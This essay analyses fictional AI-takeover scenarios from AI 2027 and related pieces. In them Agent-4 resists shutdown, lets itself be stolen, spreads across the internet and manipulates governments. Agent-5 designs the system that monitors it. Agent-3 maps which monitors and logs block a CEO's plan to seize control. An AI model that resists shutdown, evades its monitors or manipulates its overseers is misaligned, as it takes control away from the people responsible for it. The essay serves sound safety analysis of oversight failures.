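In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The rival is just as close and the evidence is the same, so the endings differ only in how two of the ten members vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the result to public pressure and the members' fear of misalignment. In this version, a public scandal makes leaders more careful, as it may have done at OpenAI in 2026.

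OpenBrain then cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they can no longer coordinate easily. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise. They isolate older copies of Agent-4 and ask each one detailed questions about its research. The copies contradict one another, which helps expose what Agent-4 has been hiding. That finally persuades the leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

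In the slowdown ending, the leaders learn about the danger from people and tests that Agent-4 doesn't control, whereas in the race ending Agent-5 largely designs the system that monitors it.

The executives who warned against slowing down are partly right. By December OpenBrain has lost its lead, in part because it has replaced Agent-4 with a weaker model that is easier to understand. But China doesn't gain control of the future as a result. The President makes the trailing American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%, and by February 2028 it is ahead again. OpenBrain could not have done this alone, so the example is more encouraging for governments than for companies.

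The race argument continues after the vote. In February the President asks for advice from Safer-3, a later model that is supposed to be trustworthy. It sets out three options: do nothing, race hard, or make a deal with China. It also mentions that racing could lead to war, possibly nuclear war. The President decides to race. Two months later, some researchers beg for more time to check an even more powerful model, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. These leaders take large risks even though their adviser has offered a compromise and explained the danger. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend this course, though they think the vote to slow down was the better choice.

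The committee in this ending also adopts a rule that all members can read the logs of each other's conversations with the AI, to stop them from using it to plot against each other. If a real company kept such logs, leaders who distrust each other would have a reason to read them.

### Three American companies a month apart

A closer race might put more pressure on leaders. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Steven Veld gives OpenBrain two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind. He also assumes that Agent-4 would resist being shut down.

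At first these companies mainly fear each other. One of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The company retrains its next model but can't rule out that the new model is hiding its faults. NeuroMorph still uses it internally because OpenBrain's lead is growing, and no AI has to persuade the company to do so.

Agent-4 starts using fear after the American government orders OpenBrain to shut it down. It has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy, and it later spreads across the internet and contacts political leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It warns that the Americans will soon have an AI powerful enough to rule the world, and that countries that don't use Agent-4 will quickly fall behind those that do. It also points out that its abilities could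 serve the leaders' personal ambitions. More than a dozen governments begin using it, cautiously at first.

Agent-4 also adds to the pressure. It secretly helps hackers and criminals, and some governments then use it for cyberdefence and policing. As the threat of war grows, many give it control of weapons.

Of the group's three scenarios, this one has the fullest account of an AI exploiting fear of a rival, grievance and crisis together. However, the AI targets governments, most of which have no comparable AI of their own and so lose less by taking the risk. The leaders of a frontier developer would be choosing between a suspect model and a slower one they already had.

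Much of what Agent-4 tells these governments is also true. At the end of the story, the United States does overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, and leads a world government. Checking the forecast's accuracy would not have revealed that the adviser had its own aims.

Another AI in the story, Elara-3, developed by Elaris, uses its influence to restrain American leaders. After Iran attacks an American-owned data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response to further AI progress, the leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them to negotiate.

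Veld gave race dynamics little weight when he changed the plot, because OpenBrain in *AI 2027* already spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment. He doesn't use the story to test whether closer rivals make leaders more reckless.

### A chief executive who fears the government

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* assumes instead that developers have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend. In it, OpenBrain's chief executive worries less about a competitor than about the government, which might nationalise his company, regulate it out of existence or push him aside.

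He has access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. He wonders whether he could secretly make all the company's models loyal to him, and he discusses it with Agent-3 because he doesn't dare ask his engineers. Agent-3 works out which monitors, logs and permissions stand in the way. As they talk, he becomes more convinced that the plan could work. In August 2027 he feels that he is running out of time and gives the order.

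The chief executive supplies the aim and the urgency, and Agent-3 helps with the plan, as the AI did at Krafton. Agent-3 doesn't exploit his fear. He uses a race argument himself, telling officials that more oversight would slow America down against China.

A later model, Agent-4, does use fear to make other leaders cautious. It is now secretly loyal to the chief executive, and when members of the government's Oversight Committee think about seizing more power, it exaggerates the risks and they give up the idea. A company that checked only reckless advice for manipulation would miss this.

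AI 2027 also warns that a chief executive using a loyal AI to take power would look almost identical from the outside to one getting help from a misaligned AI that will later turn on him. He may not be able to tell which is happening either, because he can't inspect the AI's goals. A leader's belief that the plan was his own idea is therefore poor evidence that the AI isn't using him.

The writers think weak monitoring made the takeover possible. They recommend tamper-proof oversight of everyone at the company, including its head, and suggest requiring powerful models used inside the company to follow the same written rules as its other models.

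### Objections, and what the scenarios can establish

Kokotajlo and colleagues decided how the committee voted, so the vote can't show how a real committee would behave. They say they wrote the race ending without aiming for a particular result. They kept asking what would happen next, and started over many times until they had a version they found plausible. This is a good answer to the suspicion that they worked backwards from disaster, but the story still depends on their beliefs about how leaders behave. They did write the other ending with a result in mind, to show how people might keep control.

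Wei Dai, another critic, asked why Agent-4 lets the committee cut off its shared memory without resisting, since it helps run the company's network security and should have known that researchers had caught it. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, Kokotajlo answers that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at corporate politics, that the committee might have made its decision where Agent-4 couldn't see, and that trying to escape would have been very risky. In a comment on Veld's scenario, he later admitted that Agent-4's quiet shutdown was a flaw.

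The same problem affects the race ending. The October vote seems to separate the effect of the race from the effect of AI persuasion because Agent-4 doesn't lobby anyone. A real system in its position might well have tried to, which would have made it harder to tell what had persuaded the committee.

Other critics doubt that an AI could manipulate people so well. The forecaster Nate Silver argued on his podcast that good poker players can avoid being manipulated. His co-host, Maria Konnikova, replied that this is easier in poker, where everyone knows the other players are opponents, than in life, where some offers of cooperation are real. A leader's relationship with an AI adviser is closer to life than to poker, because the adviser is useful most of the time.

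Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that they deliberately kept the persuasion ordinary, and that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is fairly convincing for the November decision, because the committee already wanted to continue. However, no lobbyist could have built the fake tool. The reply is less convincing for 2028, when officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations and generals give up control of weapons. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with short conversations don't settle whether an adviser could gain that much influence.

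A reader could also object that the leaders face very weak institutions. OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers in its secure group. Congress sends subpoenas but doesn't stop the work, and company leaders sit on the committee that is supposed to oversee them. No independent evaluator tests Agent-4 before the vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that a real company might put significantly more or less effort into catching a misaligned model. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the Trump administration's AI policy to be too sensible. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that a real developer can, at least for a few weeks, be more careful than OpenBrain is in the race ending.

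In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms writes that, as far as he can tell, nobody involved in the scenario expected events to move as fast as they do in the story. The authors had picked 2027 as the single most likely year for superhuman AI, which is different from the year by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concludes that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, and allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would move from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A few months later the group brought its forecasts forward. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully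 automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

AI 2027 put OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind, but the grading also found that the real gap between the top American companies was more like zero to two months. Veld's scenario looks more realistic than the original on this point, and American leaders would have domestic rivals to worry about as well as China.

None of these grades covers how leaders respond to a suspect model when a rival is close behind. Test scores, revenue and computing power could be checked, but the scenario places the committee's decisions in late 2027, and a real committee may never face the same choice.

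The scenarios can still show a coherent path to disaster, in which leaders go from fearing a rival to depending on a misaligned adviser through decisions that each seem reasonable to them. The AI could benefit from a race argument that people already believed, as long as it kept evidence of its own misalignment from them. A company can check whether its procedures would let an AI do this without knowing how likely the whole scenario is.

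Coherence is weak evidence of likelihood, though, and adding detail can make a story feel more probable while making it less so. AI Futures Project makes a related point about events that could delay AI. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance, none is likely on its own, but at least one probably happens (the chance is about 66% if they are independent). Similarly, a long plot can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If five decisions in the race ending each had a 70% chance of going as written, given the ones before, the whole sequence would have only a 17% chance.

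The group also runs role-playing exercises about AI races, which could provide a little evidence on likelihood. Organisers could repeat the October meeting many times, with DeepCent two months behind in half of the games and a year behind in the other half, and count the votes. The players would know it was a game, so the results would be a better guide to whether the gap matters than to how real leaders would vote.
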